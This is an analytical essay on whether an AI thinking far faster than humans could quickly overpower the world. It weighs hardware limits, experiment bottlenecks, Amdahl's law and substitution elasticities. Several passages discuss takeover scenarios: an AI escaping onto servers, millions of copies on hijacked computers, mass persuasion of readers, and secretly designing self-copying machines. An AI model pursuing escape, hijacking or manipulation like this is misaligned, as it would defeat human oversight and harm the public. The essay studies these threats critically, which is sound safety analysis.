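Patel and Singh report that Groq's specialised chips deliver about 300 tokens a second to each user of Llama 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. This is roughly ten times the speed of an H100. Groq's system avoids waiting for separate memory by storing the whole model on the chips that do the calculation. Each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so the system needs about 576 of them, in nine racks.

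In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia calculated how fast such systems could run. With existing memory technology, 128 advanced chips working together could give one user about 776 tokens a second from a model with 405 billion parameters. Better memory and faster links could bring large models to about 2,000 or a little more. The researchers think that reaching 10,000 would take smaller models, shorter inputs or new algorithms. Their figures come from a mathematical model that leaves out software delays, so the figures are closer to upper limits than to measurements.

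A fast typist types about one word a second. People speak about two and a half words a second and read about four. The comparison below assumes that a token of English text averages about three-quarters of a word.

| Tokens per second | Basis | Against typing | Against speaking | Against reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | H100, 70-billion-parameter model | 23× | 9× | 6× |
| 300 | Groq, same model | 225× | 90× | 56× |
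| 776 | Calculated for existing memory, 405-billion-parameter model | 580× | 230× | 150× |
| 2,000 | Calculated for better memory and links | 1,500× | 600× | 375× |
| 10,000 | Would need new algorithms or smaller models | 7,500× | 3,000× | 1,900× |

The first two rows describe an older model. The fastest systems of 2026 may well do better, but they would need to be faster by a very large factor to come close to a millionfold speedup. Cannell equates human thought with about 10 tokens a second, so thinking a million times faster would take 10 million tokens a second, or one every 100 nanoseconds. A model with a hundred layers would have one nanosecond for each layer. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges between chips in every layer, at 1.5 microseconds each in a large system. Those exchanges alone would take 450 microseconds per token, which would limit the model to about 2,200 tokens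 a second however fast its memory became. Getting from thousands of tokens a second to millions would require a different kind of machine, such as the engineer's dedicated circuits.

### Why tokens are a poor measure of thought

A program can print random words very quickly without thinking. A small model usually produces tokens faster than a large one, but it may need more of them to reach an answer, or never reach it. Erdil noted that GPT-4 took longer to produce each token than the older GPT-3.5, but thought it fair to say that GPT-4 "thinks faster" on difficult tasks. People also don't think at the speed they type. A mathematician may spend a morning on one line and write down very little of the work behind it.

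A language model could write far faster than its user and still be slower to respond. According to *Ultra Instinct* (2025), a typical model took about half a second to produce its first token, so it could react once or twice a second. People in conversation adjust to each other five to ten times a second.

A better test is how long a person and a machine take to finish the same task to the same standard. When GPT-4 was a leading model, one participant in the discussion of Erdil's post thought that AI was already 10 to 100 times faster on tasks that both could do. An AI has no speedup on tasks it cannot do, and on some that it can do, it may take longer than a person. Erdil said that in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed vastly more thinking time than the best human players to match them. An AI that needs long searches to solve hard problems could likewise be much faster than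 people at routine work and slower at the work that matters most.

### One fast mind or many slower ones

The same hardware can usually run one copy quickly or many copies slowly. In the calculation by Davies and colleagues, the 128 chips that give a single user 776 tokens a second could instead produce 337,000 tokens a second in total, at 28 for each user. That makes about 12,000 streams of text, each 28 times slower, with 434 times the total output.

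The total rises because the chips can read a parameter once and use it for every stream. A single stream uses 1 per cent or less of their arithmetic capacity. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to sell many moderately fast copies, though some customers will pay for speed. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from Cerebras, whose chips are the size of a dinner plate, partly to get quicker answers from models that reason at length.

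Which arrangement is more useful depends on the task. Adding up a million numbers one at a time takes 999,999 steps, but a large enough group can do it in twenty rounds by adding pairs, then pairs of results. Sandberg contrasts this with predicting the paths of three bodies that attract one another, where each step depends on the one before, so extra processors cannot reduce the number of steps. Twelve thousand slow copies would be better than the single fast one at reading every document in a ministry, but worse at a long proof.

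An AI that escaped onto ordinary servers would also have to leave its special hardware behind, as the engineer who argued for a million-fold speedup pointed out himself. His machine would be rare and conspicuous, and unless the AI could reach another one, its copies elsewhere would think only as fast as their chips allowed.

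## What can a fast mind do if its computers do not speed up with it?

In the early 2010s, a graphics programmer asked readers of the forum LessWrong to imagine being a mind of ordinary human ability running a million times faster than normal. The mind would run on an artificial cortex made of memristors, electronic parts that can store and process a signal in the same place, much as a synapse does. Its first problem would be its computer, because a gigahertz workstation would seem to run at about a kilohertz. The mind would sit in front of a very slow text terminal, in a room that was dark because no graphics chip can draw 60 million frames a second.

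A 3-gigahertz processor core runs 3 billion cycles a second. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person gets only 3,000 of those cycles in each second of its own time, and every other delay lasts a million times longer for it.

| What the mind uses | At 1,000,000× | At 1,000,000,000× |
|---|---|---|
| One 3 GHz core | 3,000 cycles per subjective second | 3 cycles per subjective second |
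| Main memory that answers in 100 nanoseconds | 0.1 second | 100 seconds |
| A network request that takes 100 milliseconds | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| A program that runs for one minute | 1.9 years | 1,900 years |
| A connection that carries 1 gigabyte a second | 1 kilobyte per subjective second | 1 byte per subjective second |

ENIAC, the room-sized American computer of 1945, could do about 5,000 additions a second. To a mind sped up a million times, one modern core would seem about that fast. At a billion-fold speedup, the core would do roughly one long multiplication per second of the mind's time, which is still much faster than a person with a pencil. The mind could use thousands of cores at once, but that would not speed up a calculation whose steps must be done in order.

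The faster a mind thinks, the more its pace of work depends on the speed of its computers. Suppose a programmer repeatedly thinks for nine minutes and then runs a program for one minute. A computer twice as fast would shorten that cycle by 5 per cent. If the programmer thought a million times faster, the nine minutes would shrink to about half a millisecond but the run would still take a minute, so a computer twice as fast would almost halve the cycle. Going from a million-fold to a billion-fold speedup in thinking would save only about half a millisecond per cycle.

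The fast programmer is still ten times faster than the ordinary one, and waiting never makes it finish later in real time. But Milan reproduces a passage from Bostrom in which a million-fold mind does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day, and that claim needs a qualification. Eight hours leave room for only 480 one-minute program runs in a row, so no line of enquiry could get more than 480 successive runs, far fewer than we would expect in a thousand years of research.

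### Working without the computer

In a 1994 article for the magazine Extropy, the economist Robin Hanson predicted that fast "uploads", his word for emulated minds, would find computers less valuable and use them less, though still a great deal. People would likewise use calculators less if each answer took a week.

Programmers who discussed the LessWrong essay disagreed about how much slow computers would limit a fast mind. One, who wrote scientific simulations, estimated that waiting for the computer took about 1 per cent of working time, and thought a mind running a million times faster would get thousands of times as much done. The essay's author pointed out that 1 per cent allows at most a hundredfold gain, and said that in video-game work the waiting took 10 to 30 per cent of the day. That programmer then revised the estimate to about 10 per cent, which limits the gain to tenfold however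 fast the mind runs.

The scientist's better reply was that the mind could work on a hundred separate parts of a project and compile them in one batch, which would raise the gain from tenfold to a thousandfold. The author objected that a year would pass before the first results came back, and the mind would have forgotten what it had been doing. The scientist answered that a mind with so much time could write immaculate notes and relearn its own code after every test. Its first project would be a compiler for highly parallel machines, and even 100,000 years of work would take only a month or so of external time.

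A new compiler needs testing, so it helps that a mind running a million times faster than a human's would take about five weeks to do 100,000 years of thinking. That is enough time for about 50,000 one-minute tests in a row. A mind running a billion times faster would finish the same thinking in 53 minutes, with time for only 53 tests.

A fast mind could try running programs in its head instead of on a computer. A person might follow one simple instruction every three seconds, so a million-fold mind would follow about 330,000 per second of external time, roughly a ten-thousandth of what one processor core can do. A billion-fold mind would follow 330 million, about a tenth of what the core can do. It could check short programs in its head almost as fast as by running them, if it made no mistakes and rarely had to look anything up in main memory. But a simulation with 10¹⁸ steps would take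 it 95 years of external time, while an H100 chip could do it in about 17 minutes if the work split up well.

Storage is less of a worry. One critic asked whether anyone had ever tried to keep a whole book in memory without writing it down, and the author answered that text takes up very little room. Typing one word a second produces about six bytes a second. That rises to 6 megabytes a second at a million-fold speedup and 6 gigabytes a second at a billion-fold one, and a good modern drive can keep up with even the higher rate.

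A fast enough mind could read text faster than its connection delivers it. A person reading four words a second takes in about 24 bytes a second. A gigabyte-a-second connection therefore delivers about forty times as much text as a million-fold mind can read, but less than a twentieth of what a billion-fold mind could read. For example, the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, has roughly 40 million lines and fills about 1.5 gigabytes, so downloading it would take a second and a half. At three subjective seconds a line, a million-fold mind could read all of it in two minutes. A billion-fold mind could read it in an eighth of a second, but would experience the download as lasting 48 years.

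A mind that was merely fast could therefore be formidable at reading code for security flaws. A person would need almost four years without sleep to read the kernel once, while the fast mind could read it hundreds of times in a day. It would be no better than an able person at recognising a flaw, and it would still have to run something to confirm that a suspected flaw was real.

Another commenter thought a fast programmer could avoid most delays by taking control of whatever it cared about. It would copy a software library, rewrite it, and email the maintainers a finished version seconds later, rather than wait subjective years for them to accept its changes. But the programmer in this example also benchmarks its new library, and it would still have to wait for that because a benchmark runs at the computer's pace.

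### A typewriter and seven billion readers

According to the essay, a fast mind with slow computers might still be dangerous. Its terminal would be of little use for engineering but would work well for writing, and the mind could try to influence the seven billion people then alive. Writing one book per subjective year, it would finish a book every 30 seconds, or about a million a year. The author expected it to master fields such as evolutionary psychology, linguistics and marketing, and eventually to tailor a message to each reader.

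Even if the mind wrote a million books a year, people would still have to read them. At four words a second, a book of 100,000 words takes about seven hours to read, which is nearly 800 years for a mind sped up a million-fold and nearly 800,000 for one sped up a billion-fold. The mind could learn from many readers at once, but it couldn't revise its approach to any one of them until that reader had responded. The essay also assumed that some message would win over each person and that the mind had "a few cognitive advantages" over humans, neither of which speed provides.

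One reader asked why a mind that had already persuaded its builders would bother with the rest of humanity, when it could instead improve its memristors, write parallel compilers and design better processors. Even a very persuasive mind, then, would probably use its influence to get the hardware and software it lacked.

### Isolation and boredom

Some readers thought the mind would go mad first. At a million-fold speedup, a three-second spoken sentence would seem to last 35 days. One critic compared this to years of solitary confinement. The essay's author thought it would be more like living in a basement with an old computer and an internet connection, which some people do by choice. He or she also proposed building two or three such minds to keep one another company. The critic replied that few hermits have lasted even a decade without human contact, and that the mind would live through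 a decade in under six minutes of ordinary time.

Hanson similarly raised the possibility that an upload might go crazy after a few hundred or a thousand years of experience, or become less and less able to learn. A mind running a million times faster would reach a thousand years of experience in under nine hours, and one running a billion times faster would reach it in 32 seconds. It could restart from an earlier backup and read its notes, but it would have to relearn whatever the notes left out.

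Nobody has run a human mind for a thousand years, so both the objection and any reply to it are guesswork. The objection applies mainly to emulations, which would inherit a human need for company. An AI of another design might not mind waiting, but it would still have to wait just as long for the answers.

### The sealed chamber

The cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z* has a room in which a year passes for every day outside. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern considers what people would do with such a room in the real world and finds surprisingly few uses. The door opens once per outside day and nothing goes in or out between openings, so the occupants live for a year on what they carried in.

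The occupants need a year's food, a source of power and somebody who knows medicine. A researcher may have to wait a year to replace a failed hard drive, or to get a reply to an email that would have let them finish the project. Scientists also rely on colleagues to notice their mistakes, and a small, isolated group can spend months on an approach that doesn't work or reinvent something standard in another field. The occupants also age, so someone who went in for two weeks and came out with several doctorates would be 14 years older.

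The chamber would be worth its cost mainly in a race. Google might pay a few million dollars to shut its main Android programmers in and get a year's bug fixes the next day, and a hedge fund might do the same with its researchers. But the programmers could not try out a prototype on users halfway through, and Google would still have to test and distribute their work outside. A server in the chamber could finish a year's calculation by tomorrow, but 365 cheap servers outside could do the same for any job that can be split into parts. Gwern could not think of a job that couldn't be split and was valuable enough to justify the expense. He expects a world with such chambers to look much like ours, with occasional bursts of progress. He compares the chambers to modafinil, a drug that lets people skip a night's sleep but has not revolutionised anything. His main exception is the study of ageing,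 because monkeys in the chamber would age 365 times as fast.

As the monkey example suggests, the occupants have an advantage over a mind in the speed-only case because everything in the chamber speeds up with them, including their laptops. Their situation is the equipped case without a working telephone.

### Four ways out of the chamber

Gwern argues that people who doubt the value of speed may be picturing the chamber. He says an emulated mind escapes four of the chamber's limits because it can communicate, can use the world's infrastructure, has options no human has, and does not age. His argument assumes a 365-fold speedup, and how well each point holds changes at speedups of a million and a billion.

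Communication suffers most. At 365 times human speed, a web page that loads in one second seems to take six minutes, which is annoying but much better than a year's silence. At a million-fold speedup it seems to take 11.6 days, and at a billion-fold speedup 32 years. Gwern's prisoners wait at most a year to hear from outside their chamber. A million-fold mind experiences a year in 32 seconds, and a billion-fold mind in 32 milliseconds. The million-fold mind therefore has a shorter wait than that whenever a reply comes within half a minute, as it usually does from a computer but seldom from a person. In 32 milliseconds, a signal in optical fibre can reach a server about 3,000 kilometres away and return, so a billion-fold mind waits longer than the prisoners ever do for a reply from any server further away.

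Infrastructure is less of a problem. The mind doesn't have to grow food, and power stations supply its electricity continuously. If a technician needs a day to replace a broken disk, the mind experiences a wait of 2,700 years at a million-fold speedup, or 2.7 million years at a billion-fold speedup. If the broken part stops the mind itself, it doesn't experience the wait and loses a day, as a person would. At a billion-fold speedup, the power supply becomes a separate problem.

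An emulation could copy and edit itself. An altered copy on the same kind of machine would keep pace with the original, so a million-fold mind could study a subjective year of the copy's behaviour in 32 seconds of real time. It would need a second fast machine, though, and would have to transfer the copy there. The LessWrong essay put a human-sized mind at a couple of hundred terabytes. Sending 200 terabytes over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second takes about four and a half hours, which is some 500 subjective years at a million-fold speedup and 500,000 at a billion-fold one.

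Freedom from ageing is the only one of the four that clearly gains from more speed. Twelve five-year doctorates would take 32 minutes for a mind sped up a million times and two seconds for one sped up a billion times, if the doctorates needed no laboratory work and Hanson's limit did not apply. Gwern concludes that speedups "could be quite effectively exploited", which is a much weaker claim than that whoever has them would win.

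### Adding the missing tools

Arguments that a fast mind would win usually rely on advantages besides speed. These advantages differ in what they would let the mind do and in whether a fast mind would have them anyway.

| Assumption | What it buys | Does speed imply it? |
|---|---|---|
| It can slow down or pause | Less boredom and lower running costs | Nearly, if it controls its own clock |
| It can switch between tasks | Progress on many projects during each wait | Yes, but not the computers to run them |
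| It has specialised programs | Fewer steps for each answer | Only where thought alone can get the program right |
| It has dedicated hardware | Less time for each step | No |
| It has many copies | More work at once and protection against loss | No |

Slowing down takes the fewest resources of these options. The essay describes a hypothetical mind that moves between several virtual worlds. At human speed it would have detailed surroundings and human company, at a thousand times that speed it would have simple graphics and other fast minds, and at a million times it would have only text. This answers the complaint about boredom. But a mind that slows to human speed for a conversation loses its speed advantage there, except that it can speed up again to think before each reply.

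Hanson doubted that very high speeds would at first be worth the price of the faster hardware, because most of an upload's colleagues would be ordinary people and the processes it managed would run at a human pace. He expected this to change once whole communities of uploads sped up together.

Switching between tasks helps much more. While the million-fold programmer waits one minute for a program, it has time to do nine minutes' worth of thinking on each of 111,000 other projects. If it had that many projects and a core for each, it would do the work of a million programmers. It might do even better, as one commenter suggested, because a single mind can replace a large software team without having to coordinate people. At a typical cloud price of five cents per core-hour, the cores would cost about $5,500 an hour, which a thief or a successful business could afford. A billion-fold programmer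 would need 111 million cores at $5.5 million an hour, if anyone had that many to rent, and each project would still get only one test a minute.

A better program can sometimes save more time than a faster chip. A crude method of sorting a million items takes about a trillion steps, or more than five minutes on one core, while a good method takes about 20 million, or a few milliseconds. A fast mind would have plenty of time to look for such improvements, and it could prove some of its programs correct without running them. In another forum discussion, one participant expected a mind only a few hundred times faster than a human to write excellent simulation software very quickly, based on much better theory. An engineer replied that the published data on biology and chemistry leave too many uncertainties for a program to resolve. If the engineer is right, the mind could write its simulator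 early but couldn't trust the results until somebody had taken more measurements.

The optimist also thought that technology able to run a mind a million times faster would probably speed up simulations too. The engineer answered that supercomputers already run at several gigahertz, and that replacing general-purpose processors with specialised ones typically makes computation only about ten times faster. That would shorten the one-minute program run to 69 subjective days for a mind sped up a million times, and to 190 subjective years for one sped up a billion times.

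The graphics programmer had already explained why more chips would not light the dark room. For a mind sped up a million times to see 60 frames per subjective second, a 3-gigahertz chip would have to draw each frame in 50 cycles. Existing methods needed around a million cycles from start to finish, however many chips shared the work. At a billion-fold speedup, the chip would have to draw 20 frames in every cycle. A reader suggested stimulating the mind's own visual imagination instead, so that it would see a black dog without a chip having to draw one. That might well work for a dog, but a picture of a new alloy would not be enough to show the mind how the alloy behaves.

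The mind cannot get round this by building a faster computer inside its own virtual world. A participant in *dragon balls hyperbolic time chamber*, a discussion of Gwern's essay, observed that "the computations still have to be done somewhere", so an emulation inside an emulation gains no speed. However, if the mind's hardware is programmable and not permanently wired for one brain, it could run other neural networks at the same speed, including networks trained to approximate slow calculations. Some fast tools would then be available from the start, but the mind would have to give up part of its hardware to use them.

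A fast mind would also need a body that can keep up with it. Hanson described an upload that thinks about 260 times faster than a human and has a body 7 millimetres tall, small enough to move as fast as it thinks. If height keeps shrinking in proportion to speed, a mind sped up a million times would need a body about as long as a bacterium, and a mind sped up a billion times would need one slightly shorter than the width of a DNA strand, both too small to hold the brain.

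Copies appear in most takeover arguments. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* treats copying and speed as separate conditions, and says that if both hold, one uploaded brain could become "a vast population of hyperfast thinkers" that humanity would be unlikely to keep up with. In a LessWrong exchange, a commenter argued that an AI would not need to be vastly superhuman to take over quickly. He imagined up to millions of copies of himself on hijacked computers, each thinking ten times faster than a person, and asked how anyone would stop them. His opponent asked whether the copies planned to convert Chinese iPhone factories to make killer robots. The commenter's case depends far more on the number of copies than on their speed, and he assumed in a footnote that many personal computers were powerful enough to run a mind and easy enough to break into.

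AI companies already run many copies of each model, and they can add more computers "at the speed of industry", in the words of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, meaning ordinary human speed. Copies of a million-fold mind would be much scarcer. The engineer whose design appeared in the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated that one such machine would need about 2,400 times as much hardware as an ordinary GPT-4 instance, based on a rumour about how many chips each instance used. A company with enough hardware for a few thousand ordinary copies might therefore be able to run only one fast copy.

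### A billion years and ten thousand experts

A forum exchange about molecular nanotechnology gives a rough idea of how much people expect from thought alone. Some takeover stories make this technology, which builds machines atom by atom, an AI's decisive invention. One participant imagined a team of 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, who could think for a billion years but run almost no experiments. They would have 10³⁰ computer operations for the whole period. He thought they would be perhaps 40 per cent likely to succeed.

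The other participant, who ran a company trying to develop such machines, answered that the team would certainly fail if it could only think. He compared its members to people who spend a billion years deciding how many fingers he was holding up behind his back. He said that atomic machines depend on some of the weaker forces between molecules, which programs that predict chemical reactions with little computation handle badly. The team could invent better programs, but it would have no way to find out which were right. His opponent replied that the same team could probably reinvent most of modern technology at the first attempt if it had every book and a great deal of film from 1900. The nanotechnologist called this hindsight, because we already know that aeroplanes work.

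The computing allowance is generous. Divided among 10,000 people over a billion years, 10³⁰ operations come to about 3 billion per person per subjective second, roughly the output of one processor core running at ordinary speed. The team's computers therefore speed up along with its thinking. If the billion years passed in one year of external time, supplying this much computing would take about 32 million H100 chips running continuously. The nanotechnologist objected that the total was equivalent to 30,000 years on the world's largest supercomputer. The proposer accepted that an AI plotting in secret would have far less, but doubted that this would change the argument much. Even with the full allowance, his 40 per cent figure covered only inventing the machines, not using them to take over.

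## How far do experiments, factories and people hold a fast mind back?

The dispute over molecular nanotechnology was about how much a mind can achieve without testing its ideas. The same question applies to any fast mind that wants to change the physical world, and simple arithmetic answers part of it.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. The formula that bears his name applies equally well to a worker who thinks faster. Suppose a task takes one unit of time at human speed, and thinking makes up a share p of it. Everything else, such as waiting for cells to grow or for a colleague to reply, takes the remaining 1 − p. If thinking becomes s times faster, it takes p/s, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole task now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so

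overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). For a task that is 99 per cent thinking, that limit is 100, which is why raising the speedup from a million-fold to a billion-fold added almost nothing in the earlier example about MIRI's scientists.

| Share of the task that is thinking | Overall speedup at 10,000× | At 1,000,000× | At 1,000,000,000× |
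|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 5,000 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 99.9999% | 9,900 | 500,000 | 999,000 |

A mind that thinks a million times faster will finish a task 500,000 times faster only if everything except thinking originally took up no more than about one millionth of the time. For a task that takes a working year of 2,000 hours, that is about seven seconds.

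The formula treats p as fixed, which is its main weakness as a guide to what a fast mind would do. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out that people who get a faster machine usually give it a bigger problem. A fast mind would likewise take on work that involves more thinking. At a million-fold speedup, it could do a thousand subjective years of planning for an experiment in about nine hours, and it would save time overall if the planning saved a day in the laboratory. The law then applies to whatever outside steps remain.

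### "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, believes that outside steps make up most of science. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that a clever enough mind can solve problems by thinking alone. He expects "not much" to happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears. He argues that reading everything ever published would not reveal how cells age, because nobody has collected the necessary data yet. Like the LessWrong commenter who criticised MIRI, he points out that physicists need colliders however clever they are. He adds that experiments on living things take "calendar time", and so does checking a simulated cell against a real one.

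A few examples give an idea of how long calendar time would seem to a fast mind.

| Outside process | External time | Wait at 1,000,000× | Wait at 1,000,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast-growing bacterium divides | 20 minutes | 38 years | 38,000 years |
| The US drug regulator gives notice of an advisory meeting | 15 days | 41,000 years | 41 million years |
| A batch of advanced chips passes through a factory | About 3 months | 250,000 years | 250 million years |
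| A laboratory mouse lives out its life | About 2 years | 2 million years | 2 billion years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that a notice period may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

A hostile AI would not seek a licence, however, and Kelly chose examples that favour his side. A treatment for ageing has to work safely in people for decades, so testing it requires decades of results or a good substitute for them, whereas a weapon can work in a day. Kelly also accepts that a very capable AI would speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, and a hundredfold speedup would bring a century of progress every year. His argument therefore doesn't justify telling readers they can relax. Kelly (2017) later listed the belief that an exploding superintelligence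 could solve most of our problems among five assumptions that lack evidence. That is a fair criticism of confident predictions of takeover, but it doesn't show that the world is safe.

### Getting more from each experiment

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, begins with cases in which people had everything they needed for an invention except the idea. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first recorded one flew in 1783. Craftsmen ground lenses more than two thousand years before anyone built a good microscope. If the present is full of similar oversights, a fast mind could find many of them without running experiments. But we know about the past ones only because somebody eventually noticed them, so nobody can say how many remain or whether any could lead to a weapon.

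The essay also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and electronic computers all arrived within about six years. It estimates that innovation ran at three or four times the pre-war rate, and notes that the experiments themselves were no faster.

The atomic bomb provides evidence for both sides. The designers of the uranium bomb trusted their calculations enough that nobody exploded one before Hiroshima, which supports the idea that thinking can replace a test. They did test the plutonium bomb, which had a harder design. But roughly nine-tenths of the project's money went on building plants and producing the uranium and plutonium, and the uranium bomb couldn't be finished until enough uranium had been produced. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought a million times faster, they would have finished the design much earlier but still had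 to wait for the factories.

*Think Twice* proposes four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, use fewer resources, run many at once, and choose the most informative ones. Automated laboratories already run many at once. The essay describes a machine that performs 1,536 chemical tests in a single cycle.

Running tests in parallel can replace a long sequence of them. Suppose exactly one of a million chemicals kills a certain bacterium. A researcher who can test mixtures could split the chemicals into two halves, see which half works, and repeat, which takes 20 rounds. Testing all million separately at the same time takes one round. If each round lasts a day, the answer comes 19 days sooner. But a million tests would fill 652 of the machines, which a mind in the speed-only case would have to buy, borrow or steal. More machines also wouldn't make the bacteria grow faster.

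Making experiments smaller speeds them up, though less than one might expect. *Think Twice* suggests replacing weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber, where thousands of drops would take as long as one from the tower. A weight takes about 3.4 seconds to fall the tower's 56 metres. The time shrinks only with the square root of the height, so to finish a thousand times sooner, the drop must be a million times shorter, about the width of a hair. To keep up with a mind running a million times faster, the grain would have to fall only about half the width of a hydrogen atom. Some chemical and electronic processes finish in a billionth of a second or less, so experiments on those could keep up if the mind had the instruments.

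### Building everything like a space probe

MIRI expects a mind that thinks much faster than a human to deal with slow tests the way space probe engineers do, by planning carefully and testing little. Google's programmers can try several designs in a day, so they test freely, but people who build space probes get only one launch, so they run simulations until they need very few expensive tests. Every test would be slow relative to the fast mind's thinking, so MIRI expects it to take the same approach to every project.

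The history of space probes supports this up to a point. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software produced figures in American units and another team's software treated them as metric. More checking would have caught the error, and a fast mind would have time to do much more of it. The Galileo probe's problem was mechanical. Its main antenna stuck partly open on the way to Jupiter, probably because lubricant had worn off while the probe was trucked across the United States. Engineers saved much of the mission by reprogramming Galileo to compress its data and send it through a small spare antenna. But they could do that only after the main antenna had failed, and an AI whose secret weapon fails on first use may not get a chance to fix it.

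Space probes also travel through an unusually predictable environment. Newton's laws describe the path to Jupiter very accurately, and nobody tries to stop the probe. Human bodies, foreign armies and voters are much harder to predict. A plan that depends on them could still work first time, but 95 per cent confidence in it is hard to justify.

The second part of MIRI's reply is about small machines, whose greatest advantage may be that they can copy themselves. MIRI says people underestimate how few doublings it takes for something undetectable to spread everywhere. One gram of a self-copying machine or microbe becomes a billion tonnes after 50 doublings. At one doubling a day, that takes seven weeks, if the raw materials last.

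Once a self-copying machine existed, its doubling time would matter far more than its designer's speed of thought. A slow mind that released the same microbe would wait the same seven weeks. The fast mind's advantage would come in the design stage, where it could give each result centuries of thought before choosing the next experiment. Living bacteria prove that self-copying machines are possible, but giving them new behaviour means making the DNA, inserting it and waiting for the cells to grow, and each attempt takes hours or days.

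### How much can a mind learn from very little?

Planning can replace testing only when the planner already knows enough to predict the result. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky made a bold claim about how little evidence a mind needs. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory at that stage.

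titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, answered that a webcam would show apples falling but not why they fall. Newton's theory says that all masses attract one another, yet two apples that fall side by side do not visibly move together. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. titotal calculates that in empty space they would take five days to meet. The correct figure is a little over one day, but that is no help to the webcam, because in ten seconds each apple would move about a nanometre.

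To arrive at Newton's theory, the mind would have to guess that a mass about 25 orders of magnitude larger than anything in the picture is out of sight. Simpler explanations would fit just as well, such as a camera in an accelerating spaceship or ground that pulls on everything equally. titotal illustrated the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity.

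Defenders of the claim reply that the equations of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few pictures contain megabytes. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power might therefore list every short theory and find the right one among those consistent with the pictures. Critics answer that the reasoner must also work out that there is a camera, a planet and an apple tree, and that a description of all this could be much longer than the equations. Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be under consideration, which is easier to defend. But a mind considering thousands of theories still needs an experiment to choose between them before it builds anything.

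No real AI would start with only three pictures, as titotal acknowledges. titotal expects that an AI given the results of all the historical experiments could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did. OMN (2023), in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, goes further and argues that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is a contradiction, because inferences have to build on one another in sequence and a system can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere. If OMN is right, speed would help in one way, since a fast mind is best at working through long sequences. It could also reuse everything people have already learned.

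A fast mind would have a great deal of existing research to reuse. If the world's scientific papers number 100 million and average 5,000 words, a mind running a million times faster than a human's, at four words per subjective second, could read them all in a day and a half, provided someone delivered them fast enough. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers, and that a separate set described opposite effects from fish oil. He suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing any laboratory work, and a clinical trial published three years later found some benefit. A fast mind could look for millions of such connections, but it would still need something like that trial to learn which were real.

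### How well can thinking replace experiments?

Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 10 per cent cheaper compared with laboratory work, researchers use about 5 per cent more thinking for each unit of laboratory work when σ is 0.5, and about 20 per cent more when σ is 2.

The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on thinking (L) and physical inputs (K), it is

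output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If K and L both start at 1, output is also 1. How far output can then rise as L, the amount of thinking, increases and K stays fixed depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(½ + ½/L). This is Amdahl's law for a task that is half thinking, and even unlimited thinking can only double output. At 0.8, ρ is −¼ and the limit on output is 2⁴, or 16. At 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no limit, and a million times as much thinking gives a thousand times the output.

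| Elasticity | A million times the thinking | A billion times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 15.6 | 16 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 32,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 250,000 | 250 million | No limit |

A small change in elasticity therefore greatly changes what a fast mind can do. The weights matter too. If thinking had a weight of 99 per cent, the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 100.

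Most estimates of this are for AI research, where the physical input is computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that thinking and computing can easily replace each other.

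But AI models also grew, so a realistic test of a new idea needed more computing power every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-full-size experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, their estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

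Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations and, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training. They point out that this implies the number of possible full-size experiments never changed, which could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

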